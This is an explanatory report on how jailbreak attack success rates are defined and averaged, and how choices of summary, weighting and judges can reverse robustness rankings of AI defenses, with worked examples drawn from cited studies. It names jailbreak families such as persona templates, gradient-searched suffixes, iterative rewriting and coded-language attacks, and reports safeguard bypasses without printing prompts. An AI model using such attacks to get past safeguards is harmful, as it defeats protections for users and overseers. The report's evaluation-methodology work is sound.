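# How averaging attack success rates across jailbreaks distorts robustness claims

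## What an attack success rate measures

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something harmful it would normally refuse, such as writing malware or planning a fraud. Researchers measure how well a jailbreaking method works by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it worked. Researchers who study defenses usually try several methods against a model, average the rates, and cite a low average as evidence that the defense is robust. The strength of that evidence depends on choices they made before averaging: which methods to include, how many tries to allow, and who or what would decide whether a response was harmful. Readers often cannot see these choices.

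People outside research also read about these rates. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), written partly for policymakers, linked better training against attacks to falling success rates for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. A single jailbreak can also prompt government action. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. The controls had ended by June 30. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the industry still has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

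### Goals, attacks, defenses and judges

An evaluation starts from a list of goals, which are plainly worded harmful requests that an attacker wants the model to answer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test set, contains 510 goals, ranging from cybercrime to copyright violation. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual size of such sets as 100 to 500 goals.

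An attack is a method of getting a model to answer a request. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), treats it as a way of turning the plain request P into a new prompt P′, which goes to the model. Success still depends on whether the response answers P. If an attack disguises a request for malware as a story, it succeeds when the response would help someone write malware, regardless of how good the story is.

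Attacks that work in similar ways form an attack family:

- Human-written templates wrap any request in a fixed frame, such as a fictional scene or a cipher.
- Repeated random variation makes small random changes to the prompt and tries again until one version gets through.
- Automated search improves the prompt step by step. Some versions follow gradients, which are signals inside the model that show which change of wording would make compliance likelier, and these need access to the model's weights. Others have a second language model rewrite the prompt in the light of the target's replies.
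- Live human testers probe a system by hand. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) came from experienced testers, some through Anthropic's bug bounty program and others from government institutes in Britain and the United States.

The boundaries between attack families are partly a matter of convention. Xu and colleagues classify GPTFuzzer, which mutates a stock of ready-made prompts, as template-based. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 11 attacks, groups it with attacks driven by a language model. Anyone who averages by family first has to decide where such attacks belong.

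A defense is any training, filter or prompt that a developer adds to make attacks fail. Some defenses change the model itself, mainly through training, while others leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. Anthropic uses both for Fable 5. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests and runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges and block those that look harmful.

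The judge decides whether a response counts as a success. It may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another model. Human labor is expensive, so most studies automate the judging. Beyer and colleagues found that some studies used classifiers trained for a single paper, some used general-purpose models with custom grading instructions, and some did not specify their method.

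### From a table of results to one number

With one attack, one attempt per goal and one judge, the definition is short. Let n be the number of goals, and let sᵢ be 1 if the judge marks the response to goal i as a success and 0 if not. Then

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

An attack that succeeds on 30 of 200 goals has an attack success rate (ASR) of 15%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while the figure is usually the share of goals. *HarmBench* uses a different formula, which takes one goal at a time and averages over the different prompts that an attack produced for it.

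The definition stops being short once there is more than one attempt or more than one judge. Suppose an attack makes three attempts on each of four goals:

| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success |
| B | failure | failure | success |
| C | failure | disputed | failure |
| D | failure | failure | failure |

A strict judge scores the disputed cell as a failure, and a lenient judge scores it as a success. If only the first attempt on each goal counts, the ASR is 25%, or one goal in four. If all twelve attempts count equally, it is 33% under the strict judge and 42% under the lenient one. If a goal counts as soon as any attempt on it succeeds, the figures are 50% and 75% respectively. All of these figures, from 25% to 75%, come from the same model, the same attack and the same twelve responses.

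A full evaluation is a larger table of the same kind. Each cell holds a 1 or a 0 and has five labels: the goal, the attack, the attempt, the seed and the judge. (The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run, so a new seed means repeating the whole run with different random choices.) An evaluation with 200 goals, ten attacks, 20 attempts, three seeds and two judges has 240,000 cells. To report one headline number, the researchers need a rule for combining results across each of the five labels.

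An attack success rate depends on the rules used to combine results across attempts, goals, attacks, judges and seeds. He et al., for instance, take the maximum over attempts, so that one success is enough for a goal, and then the mean over goals. Results from different attacks might be combined by a plain mean, a weighted mean or the highest value, and judges' verdicts by a vote or by choosing one judge. A study that runs everything once also applies a rule to the seeds, since it uses one and ignores the rest.

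The order of the steps matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues found two different calculations labelled "Top-1". In one paper, the researchers counted a goal as a success if any of several prompts worked on it, then averaged over the goals. In another, the researchers calculated each prompt's success rate over all the goals, then reported the highest.

A recent evaluation shows how much the rules can affect a real result. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of attack, drawing on 7,826 goals. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated it as one. Franco calculated the success rate by dividing by the number of attempts, not the number of goals.

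| Attack family | Successes / attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search over prompts | 667 / 7,826 | 8.52% |
| Rewriting after each refusal | 333 / 4,346 | 7.66% |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 / 7,826 | 3.00% |
| Fixed obfuscation | 80 / 46,956 | 0.17% |

Pooling all the attempts gives a success rate of 2.0% (1,315 of 66,954), weighting each family equally gives 4.8%, and reporting only the strongest family gives 8.5%. The pooled figure is so low because the obfuscation family has six variants, each tried on all 7,826 goals, so the weakest attacks supply 70% of the attempts. That weight came from the layout of the experiment rather than from a decision about how much obfuscation should count.

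The rows also differ in other ways. One attempt by tree search is a whole search, up to three rounds deep, while one attempt at obfuscation is a single fixed rewrite. The family that rewrites after each refusal covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm. The rates also depend on the judges' voting rule. For tree search and persuasion together, the rate against Opus 4.8 is 5.76% with four votes out of five, 10.39% if one vote is enough, and 1.37% if all five judges must agree.

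### What the number is an estimate of

All of these figures are arithmetically correct. To choose among them, we need to know what quantity the researchers wanted to measure. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand, and they call the figure a study produces the estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft base their account of attack success rates on this distinction, which they take from inferential statistics and social science measurement theory.

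In their account, the estimand comes from a threat model. In computer security, a threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can spend. Theirs has three parts:

- The success criteria, s, settle which responses really are harmful. Where a law or a company policy defines misconduct, one can think of s as the ruling of an expert who applies it without error.
- The goal distribution, D, describes which harmful requests are of interest and how often each one comes up.
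- The conditions, C, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. They settle, for example, whether the attacker can tune prompts on the target system itself or must prepare them on a different model and hope that they carry over.

For an attack that gets one attempt per goal, the estimand is then a probability:

α = Pr[ s(R, P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

Here P is the plain request and R is the model's response to the attack's version of it. Experimenters cannot observe α, so they replace D with the n goals in the test set and s with a judge. The result is the ASR.

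If the attacker gets 50 attempts and needs only one success, α becomes the probability that at least one of 50 responses is harmful. This is a different quantity from the probability that a single response is harmful, and more data on one will not turn it into the other. The same is true of the rules in the previous section, so the choice between a mean and a maximum determines what the study measures.

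In Franco's tree search results, Opus 4.8 gave harmful responses on 8.52% of attempts and Fable 5 on 5.02%. Among the attempts that got an answer, the rates were almost equal, at 10.13% and 9.74%. The comparison changes because Fable 5 often returned an empty response. It answered only 56.1% of the tree search and persuasion attempts combined, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. The rate over all attempts measures how often an attacker gets harmful material, since an empty response is no use to an attacker, while the rate over answered attempts measures how safely the model behaves once it engages.

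Ordinary benchmarks have the same ambiguity. A 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

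Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison of success rates. One is conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands, the quantities being estimated, have to be comparable. They illustrate it with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on the standard one. Both percentages measure three-year survival. Suppose the researchers had instead compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Fewer people die in two years than in three, so the new treatment would look better even if it were no more effective. Neither a larger trial nor a significance test would fix this. Jailbreak papers have made the equivalent comparison between an attack with hundreds of tries per goal and an attack with one.

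The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that each rate must soundly measure its own estimand. A rate can be invalid because some of the requests used as goals are not actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities in a published set of 160 against the OpenAI policy that the requests were supposed to violate. Compliance would clearly break the policy in one case, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. The original study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category on two OpenAI models, and much of that "success" was presumably the models doing what they were allowed to do. Errors by the judge can also make a rate invalid, and they are most troublesome when the judge makes more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's.

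Using the same test does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trained the new version of a model on the test questions, its score is not comparable with the old version's. The tests also do not always have to be identical. A study of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, but the results can be comparable if both sets use the same definition of toxic speech.

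### Three claims that rest on one number

By itself, an attack success rate (ASR) describes one set of responses, but readers use it to support at least three kinds of claim: that one attack beats another, that one defense beats another, and that a system is robust. Each kind of claim requires different evidence.

To show that one attack beats another, researchers have to hold the model, the goals, the judge and the budget (the resources an attack may use on each goal) fixed and change only the attack. They can control most of this, but the budget takes some care because attacks use different resources. For example, He and colleagues count calls to the target model separately from calls to any helper model that writes the prompts. They found that some attacks make few calls to one and many to the other, so which attack is better depends partly on which resource the attacker is short of.

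For a claim about defenses, the attacks should instead stay fixed while the system changes, but this is hard to arrange. Franco ran tree search and persuasion against three Claude models on the same goals and found success rates of 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later and used a newer model to write the attacks. Franco therefore considers the direction of the difference between the two Fable models defensible, but not its size.

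The comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is firmer because both models faced the same attacking model, and Fable 5 has the lower rate however many of the five judges must agree. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the voting rule as well as on the change of attacker. Opus 4.8 has the lower rate when at least three judges must agree and the higher rate when one or two are enough. Anyone who cites this ranking should give the rule.

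The claim that a system is robust is the hardest to support, because there is no second system to compare it with. In a comparison, a judge that is equally lenient toward both systems may not change the ranking, but here its errors directly affect the result, as does the choice of attacks. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier and stated that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, which means a success rate below 1% for one known attack. That rate is relevant to whether Anthropic fixed the problem, but it is hardly evidence about techniques that nobody has reported yet.

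Some of the most important evidence about robustness comes from showing that a failure is possible, rather than from measuring a rate over goals. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often seek such an existence proof with no intention of measuring how common the failure is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work with most of the leading AI developers, Davies reported success against every frontier model the team had tested, although better safeguards had made the work much harder. The team was looking for universal jailbreaks, which allow a range of harmful uses and keep working over many exchanges. Its 100% success rate is the share of models that skilled people with time to spend were able to jailbreak. A model they jailbroke can still have an average ASR of 2% against a standard set of automated attacks.

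## The average, the strongest attack and any attack that works

A researcher who tests several attacks on one defense gets a success rate for each and usually wants a single figure. Three summaries are common, and each fits a different kind of attacker.

Suppose there are n goals and m attacks, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if attack j succeeds on goal i and 0 if it fails. Averaging sᵢⱼ over the goals gives ASRⱼ, the success rate of attack j.

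The mean ASR averages these rates, with weights w that add up to 1. In a plain average every weight is 1/m.

mean ASR = w₁ASR₁ + w₂ASR₂ + … + wₘASRₘ

The strongest-attack ASR is the highest rate in the list. In the formulas below, Σᵢ is the sum over the goals and maxⱼ is the largest value among the attacks.

strongest-attack ASR = maxⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ ]

The any-attack ASR is the share of goals on which at least one attack succeeds:

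any-attack ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ]

The strongest-attack ASR is the highest average success rate that any single attack achieves over the goals, while the any-attack ASR is the average over the goals when the best attack is chosen separately for each one.

The mean success rate describes an attacker who picks an attack at random, with each attack's weight as its probability. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines such an average for the case where the defender knows how often the attacker will choose each attack. Defenders seldom know this, and using an unweighted average amounts to assuming that the attacker has no preference, even for attacks that work.

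The strongest-attack ASR applies to an attacker who has to pick one attack for all goals, such as someone who posts a single template online for others to use. The any-attack ASR applies to an attacker who can try every attack on each goal and keep whatever works.

For the same results, the mean ASR cannot exceed the strongest-attack ASR, because an average is never higher than the largest value in it. The any-attack ASR is at least as high as the strongest-attack ASR, because it counts every goal the strongest attack succeeds on, plus any that only other attacks succeed on.

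### Three defenses in three different orders

The choice of summary can reverse a ranking of defenses. The table covers ten goals, four attacks and three imaginary defenses, and lists the goals on which each attack succeeds against each defense.

| Defense | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Mean | Strongest attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
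| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| C | none | none | none | all ten | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The defenses rank B, C, A from best to worst by mean ASR. They rank B, A, C by ASR under the strongest attack, and A, B, C by any-attack ASR. Defense A is therefore last by the mean but first by any-attack ASR.

The comparison of A with B is more surprising, because B does better against every attack. Each attack succeeds on 20% of goals against B and 30% against A. But A always fails on the same three goals, so an attacker gains nothing by switching methods, while each new attack on B succeeds on two goals that the earlier ones didn't.

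Defense C has a lower average attack success rate than A, but anyone who knows attack 4 can get it to answer all ten requests.

### How weak attacks dilute an average

Defense C is a small case of dilution. If one attack succeeds on 90% of goals and nine others never succeed, the mean is 9%. Adding 90 more attacks that never succeed lowers the mean to 0.9%, but the defense is as easy to break as before.

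Adding an attack can lower the mean ASR, but it can never lower the strongest-attack or any-attack ASR. Random variation does tend to push a maximum upward, as the section on variation between runs explains. A reader who has only the mean can still calculate a range for the strongest-attack ASR. With m equally weighted attacks, it is at least the mean and at most m times the mean, up to 100%. For example, if the mean over ten attacks is 9%, the strongest attack's ASR could be anywhere from 9% to 90%.

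Published results can come close to the invented ones. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 attacks on 100 goals against several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The strongest attack on Claude Sonnet 4, a template that embeds the request in a chain of other prompts, succeeded on 60% of the goals. The second strongest reached 44%, and ten of the 19 reached 2% or less. The plain average of all 19 rates is 9.7%.

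Some of these attacks did worse than no attack. When Luo and Han sent the harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in plain words, up to five times each, they got harmful answers to 5% of them. Three well-known templates that ask the model to play a fixed persona got 0%, 0% and 1% with the same number of tries. Luo and Han suspect that developers now train models against these personas, and they dropped the templates from their later tests, which used five of the 19 attacks. Those five average 25.2% against Claude Sonnet 4, more than twice the average of all 19, while the strongest-attack ASR is 60% for both sets.

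This effect can be unintentional. A team may keep every old attack in its test suite to be thorough, and the average success rate will tend to fall as those attacks go out of date.

### What a table of success rates leaves open

Papers usually print one rate per attack. From such a table a reader can work out the mean and find the strongest attack, but the any-attack ASR depends on which goals each attack won. The table only sets limits on it:

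largest ASRⱼ ≤ any-attack ASR ≤ the smaller of 100% and ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₘ

The any-attack ASR equals its lower limit, the strongest attack's ASR, when the weaker attacks succeed only on goals that the strongest attack also succeeds on. It equals the sum of the individual ASRs when no two attacks succeed on the same goal. For defense A, the limits are 30% and 100%, and the any-attack ASR is 30%. For defense B, the limits are 20% and 80%, and the any-attack ASR is 80%.

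The true rates at which at least one attack works are 30% for defense A and 80% for defense B. Estimating these rates by assuming that the attacks succeed independently gives 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% for A and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% for B, so both values are wrong and the defenses are ranked in the wrong order.

In practice the limits can be too wide to settle a comparison. Luo and Han tested filters that read a model's response and block it if it looks harmful. They compared many configurations on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. One used WildGuard alone. Another combined Llama Guard, XGuard and GuardReasoner, and any one of the three could block the response.

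| Attack on GPT-3.5 | WildGuard alone | Three other filters |
|---|---|---|
| Template with an optimized suffix | 12% | 1% |
| Suffixes from gradient search | 20% | 7% |
| Instruction not to refuse | 6% | 2% |
| Request embedded in a chain of prompts | 60% | 89% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 35% | 8% |
| **Mean** | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| **Strongest attack** | 60% | 89% |
| **Any attack (limits)** | 60–100% | 89–100% |

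The three filters have a lower mean attack success rate than WildGuard and do better on four of the five attacks, but they do much worse on the strongest attack. The same reversal appears on Vicuna, an open model, where the means are 30.0% for WildGuard and 20.2% for the three filters, and the strongest attacks reach 65% and 85%. If an attacker can try all five attacks, the ranges of possible success rates overlap, so the table cannot show which configuration is safer. Settling this would require the result of each of the five attacks on each of the 100 requests.

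### The earlier debate about image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers had this argument years earlier. They work with adversarial examples, which are images altered, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels them. Their papers on defenses often listed the classifier's error rate under each of several attacks.

In *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for adversarial attacks, Goodfellow (2018) objected to using lists of error rates under different attacks as proof of a strong defense. In a made-up example, a defense has error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. It seems to hold against two of the three, but a real attacker would choose "the most effective attack, not a random attack". Goodfellow thought it better to report the maximum, 99%, which at least shows that the defense is broken.

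The maximum can also understate how often an attacker succeeds. Suppose there are n images and n attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on exactly one image, a different one each time. The classifier's error rate under each attack is 1/n, so the maximum is also 1/n and approaches zero as n grows, yet an attacker who tries every attack on each image always succeeds. Goodfellow's attack bundling accounts for this by running every attack on each image, keeping the most damaging result, and then computing the error rate. The same calculation for jailbreaks gives the any-attack ASR.

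Even a bundled rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because an attack outside the bundle might fool the classifier on images where every bundled attack failed.

Bundling also assumes that the attacker can test attacks first, and Goodfellow lists situations where this assumption fails. The attacker may not see the classifier's output, or may have too little time. A randomized defense may respond differently when the attacker reuses an input that worked. A service may ban accounts that seem to be testing attacks, although an attacker with a private copy of the model can test on that copy instead.

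Some of these obstacles matter less for jailbreaks. A chatbot's user sees the response, and someone who wants harmful text needs it only once, so it makes little difference if the same prompt fails the next day. Account bans are a more serious obstacle. Luo and Han mention that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. Against such a provider, the any-attack ASR may overstate what one person with one account could do with the same attacks.

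The gap between the strongest-attack and any-attack rates has to be measured. In Goodfellow's own test on handwritten digits, combining a low-compute search, a high-compute search and random noise was only slightly stronger than using the high-compute search alone, though repeating the searches from new starting points strengthened the combination further. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing defenses, recommends reporting results per example, which again means combining the attacks on each image first. It calls this strictly more useful than reporting per attack, but concedes that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-example result.

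Anyone who wants to copy their formula should check it first. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the classifier labels image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if not. The quantity they recommend is

meanₓ minₐ f(a(x))

which credits the classifier with an image only if it withstands every attack. Subtracting this from 1 gives the counterpart of the any-attack ASR. At least one machine-readable copy of the guide prints the formula in two versions, one with "min" in place of "mean". Both versions reject an alternative, "minₐ maxₓ", that cannot be right either, since it would equal 1 if the classifier got a single image right under each attack. The per-attack figure that Carlini and colleagues argue against in words is minₐ meanₓ f(a(x)).

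Their remark about the worst single attack can be checked against Maini, Wong and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2020), which reports both kinds of result. It tests classifiers against three types of small pixel change, using several attacks of each type. The table converts the paper's accuracies into error rates for classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The training methods differ in how they combine the three types.

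| Data | Training method | Mean of three types | Worst type | All attacks, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Multi steepest descent | 34.8% | 37.3% | 41.6% |
| Digits | Worst type for each image | 44.8% | 49.0% | 57.9% |
| Digits | All types together | 45.2% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Photographs | Multi steepest descent | 44.9% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Photographs | All types together | 46.2% | 57.5% | 59.4% |
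| Photographs | Worst type for each image | 51.3% | 60.6% | 65.1% |

Going by the per-type rates alone, every figure in the last column could have been as high as 100%. The actual figures are one to nine points above the worst type, which supports Carlini and colleagues. Within each dataset, all three summaries also rank the methods in the same order. But the mean hides the size of one difference. On the digits, training on the worst type and training on all types are almost tied on the mean, but more than seven points apart when the attacker can choose.

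Maini and colleagues also list an older digit classifier. Its average error across the attacks is slightly lower than that of multi steepest descent (34.0% versus 34.8%), but its error when the attacks are combined is much higher (at least 61% versus 41.6%). This comparison is rough because the older figures come from another team that used different attack strengths.

Jailbreaks may not overlap as much as image attacks do, because three ways of altering pixels may have more in common than a cipher and an appeal to sympathy.

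### Two leaderboards for the same models

Dai and colleagues published separate rankings for the average and the worst case. They tested 16 image classifiers with built-in defenses against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, or 180 attacks in all. For each attack, they calculated a competitiveness ratio by dividing the model's accuracy by that of a model they had trained specifically against that attack, then multiplying by 100. One leaderboard ranks the models by their average ratio across the attacks, and the other ranks them by their lowest ratio.

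The top three on the average score 67.76, 65.44 and 63.54. A different three lead in the worst case, with scores of 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, and they rank fourth to sixth on the average.

The difference between 3.30 and 2.47 is little reason to choose one model over another, since each fails almost completely under some attack. It matters more that no model scored above 3.30 in the worst case, which no one would expect from an average of 67.76. The worst-case score corresponds to the strongest-attack ASR rather than the any-attack ASR, because it takes the minimum over whole attacks instead of combining them image by image.

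The figure of 3.30 is a percentage of the specially trained model's accuracy, so if that model is right on 50% of images, a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of 1.65%. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with three of the same authors, mistakenly restates the ratio as 3.30% robustness against the worst attack. The mistake doesn't change the main conclusion. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.30 implies an accuracy of at most 3.3%, which is below the 10% that random guessing among the ten categories would get.

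The choice of summary can also influence how developers build a defense. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues tracked the average and worst-case ratios while they trained a model. With more training, the average rose but the worst case fell, which they traced to attacks that warp the image elastically. A developer who watched only the average would have kept training and lowered the worst-case ratio further.

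### Averaging only the most successful attacks

Some evaluators use a summary between the average and the worst case. OpenAI (2024) used one such measure, goodness@0.1, for one of the four jailbreak tests in its o1 system card (a safety report published with a model). The measure follows StrongReject, an academic benchmark, and the card defines it as the model's safety against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques "per prompt".

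In the per-prompt method, the evaluator ranks the attacks separately for each goal by how well they did on it, averages the results of the top tenth, and then averages over the goals. Different attacks may count for different goals. An evaluator could instead use the same attacks for every goal, namely the tenth with the highest overall rates. If the fraction is small enough to include only one attack, the per-prompt method gives the any-attack ASR and the alternative gives the strongest-attack ASR. If the fraction is 100%, both give the mean.

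The table shows the per-prompt success rate for the three imaginary defenses as the number of attacks counted for each goal rises from one to four.

| Attacks counted per goal | Defense A | Defense B | Defense C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 100% | A, B, C |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 50% | A, B, C |
| 3 | 30% | 27% | 33% | B, A, C |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 25% | B, C, A |

For defense B, only one attack succeeds on each of the eight vulnerable goals, so counting two attacks halves the rate and counting three cuts it to a third. Defense A's rate does not change, because every attack succeeds on its three weak goals. Changing the cutoff produces all three rankings from the earlier example, so the cutoff is as much a choice as the summary itself.

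A tail average resists dilution better than the mean does, but adding weak attacks can still lower it. With ten attacks, one of which succeeds on 90% of goals while the rest always fail, the top tenth is one attack and the result is 90%. If the evaluators add ten more useless attacks, the top tenth becomes two attacks and the result drops to 45%. Comparing two such figures therefore requires knowing how many attacks were tested for each, but the o1 card's description of the measure gives only the percentage of attacks averaged.

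Readers can't tell from a benchmark's name which summary a developer used. OpenAI's later card for o3 and o4-mini also lists StrongReject, but describes the jailbreak measure only as the rate at which outputs are not unsafe. Comparing StrongReject scores from the two cards is unwise without knowing whether the calculation changed.

### Averages of percentage reductions

Papers that test a defense often report how much it lowered the success rates instead of what the rates were afterward. This can mean two different calculations. Let ASRⱼ be the rate of attack j without the defense and ASR′ⱼ its rate with the defense:

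average of the reductions = (1/m) Σⱼ (ASRⱼ − ASR′ⱼ) / ASRⱼ

reduction in the average = (Σⱼ ASRⱼ − Σⱼ ASR′ⱼ) / Σⱼ ASRⱼ

Suppose a defense lowers one attack's success rate from 100% to 50% and another's from 10% to 0%. The reductions are 50% and 100%, which average 75%. But the average success rate falls from 55% to 25%, a reduction of about 55%. The results differ because averaging the reductions gives both attacks equal weight, while the reduction in the average weights each attack by its original success rate. When the reductions are averaged, stopping an attack that rarely worked can therefore offset failing to stop one that nearly always did.

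Luo and Han use the average of the reductions as their main measure of a defense. In their tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, this differs little from the reduction in the average, because all five attacks succeeded on at least 91% of goals before any defense and so have almost equal weights. For WildGuard, the average of the reductions is 70.8% and the reduction in the average is 70.5%.

On GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, attack success rates without a defense range from 2% to 74%, and the two calculations give different results. Luo and Han tested two of their recommended configurations on this model with 200 goals: one with two filters on the prompt and two on the response, and one with two filters on the prompt only, which needs about a fifth of the memory.

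| Attack on GPT-5.4-mini | No defense | Four filters | Two filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with an optimized suffix | 74.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 52.0% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Request embedded in a chain of prompts | 7.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Instruction not to refuse | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffixes from gradient search | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| **Average of the reductions** | | 92.3% | 90.4% |
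| **Reduction in the average** | | 98.9% | 84.3% |
| **Strongest remaining attack** | | 1.0% | 21.5% |

One attack gets past the smaller configuration on more than a fifth of the goals, while no attack gets past the four filters on more than 1%. On the published measure, the two are only 1.9 points apart (92.3% against 90.4%), which makes the smaller configuration look almost as good.

The near-tie comes mostly from the attack that uses gradient search. It succeeded on four goals out of 200 without a defense and on one with four filters. That single goal lowers the reduction for this attack from 100% to 75% and the four-filter average by five points. With two filters, rewriting by a language model still succeeded on 43 goals, which together lowered the two-filter average by only about eight points. If the gradient-search attack had never worked on the undefended model, its percentage reduction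 would have been undefined, and Luo and Han would have had to leave it out of the average.

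## Which attacks and requests are counted, and with what weight

An average over several attacks gives each one a weight, whether or not anyone chose it. In a plain average of eleven attacks, each has a weight of 1/11, so a family with seven of them has 64% of the total weight. A family's size depends on how many variants researchers have published and how many of those the evaluators ran. Neither is a good guide to how often attackers use that kind of attack. Requests are weighted in the same way, so if a test set contains the same request in ten wordings, that request counts ten times.

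An average can include rows that are not attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models and also sent the same requests in plain words. With a Qwen3 model as judge, counting the plain requests as a ninth row lowers the mean success rate from 26.8% to 24.7% but does not change the order of the models. Vicuna has a higher success rate than Llama 2 under all eight attacks and than Qwen3-8B under seven, so only a very lopsided set of weights could make Vicuna look safer than either.

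### When one attack appears many times

Suppose m attacks have a mean success rate of M, and an evaluator adds c near-copies of an attack whose success rate is r. If the copies do as well as the original, the new mean is

(mM + cr) / (m + c)

which gets closer to r with every copy. Take five attacks with success rates of 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, which average 40%. Five near-copies of the strongest raise the mean to 50%, while five near-copies of the weakest lower it to 30%. The defense is the same in all three cases.

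It is often unclear what counts as a copy of an attack, because most attacks have settings and each setting could count as a separate attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two attacks on the open model Mistral-7B with the same 100 goals and the same judge. One was PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. Its success rate ranged from 17% to 69% across nine configurations. The other attack teaches the target a made-up code and then sends the request in that code, and its success rate ranged from 0% to 81% across 36 configurations.

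The mean success rate for these results depends on how configurations are counted. It is 75% if each attack is represented by its best configuration, 27.8% if each is represented by the average of its configurations, and 20.7% if all 45 configurations count as separate attacks. The last figure is the lowest because the coded attack then has four-fifths of the weight, and most of its configurations rarely work.

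Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend reporting how far an attack's best configuration is above its average one, measured as (best − mean) / best. This is 0 when all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. It was 0.425 for PAIR and 0.803 for the coded attack. They also recommend reporting the share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeds, which is the any-attack ASR computed over a single attack's configurations. This share was 88% for PAIR and 100% for the coded attack.

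### One table, three rankings

The 11-attack comparison by He and colleagues can be used to test how weights affect published results. They ran every attack on five models, with the same 200 goals from HarmBench, the same judge and a limit on calls to the target model. Their three families of attacks are very unequal in size: three attacks use hand-crafted templates, one repeats random variations of the prompt, and seven use a language model to write or improve prompts.

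He and colleagues average each attack's results over the five models. The averages below instead combine each model's results over the attacks. They were calculated for this report from the published success rates and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Templates (3 attacks) | Random variation (1) | Model-driven (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.3% | 92.0% | 52.5% |
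| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 54.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.3% | 93.0% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.8% | 96.0% | 80.9% |

An evaluator can turn each row into one number in at least three reasonable ways. They can give equal weight to every attack, to every family of attacks, or to just two groups, human-written and automated attacks.

| Model | Equal weight per attack | Three families | Two groups | Strongest attack |
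|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.5% | 50.6% | 43.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.7% | 71.3% | 63.4% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 63.5% | 67.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.7% | 85.2% | 80.8% | 99.0% |

gpt-oss-20b looks more robust than GPT-4o when each attack has equal weight, less robust when each of the three families has equal weight, and more robust again when each of the two groups does.

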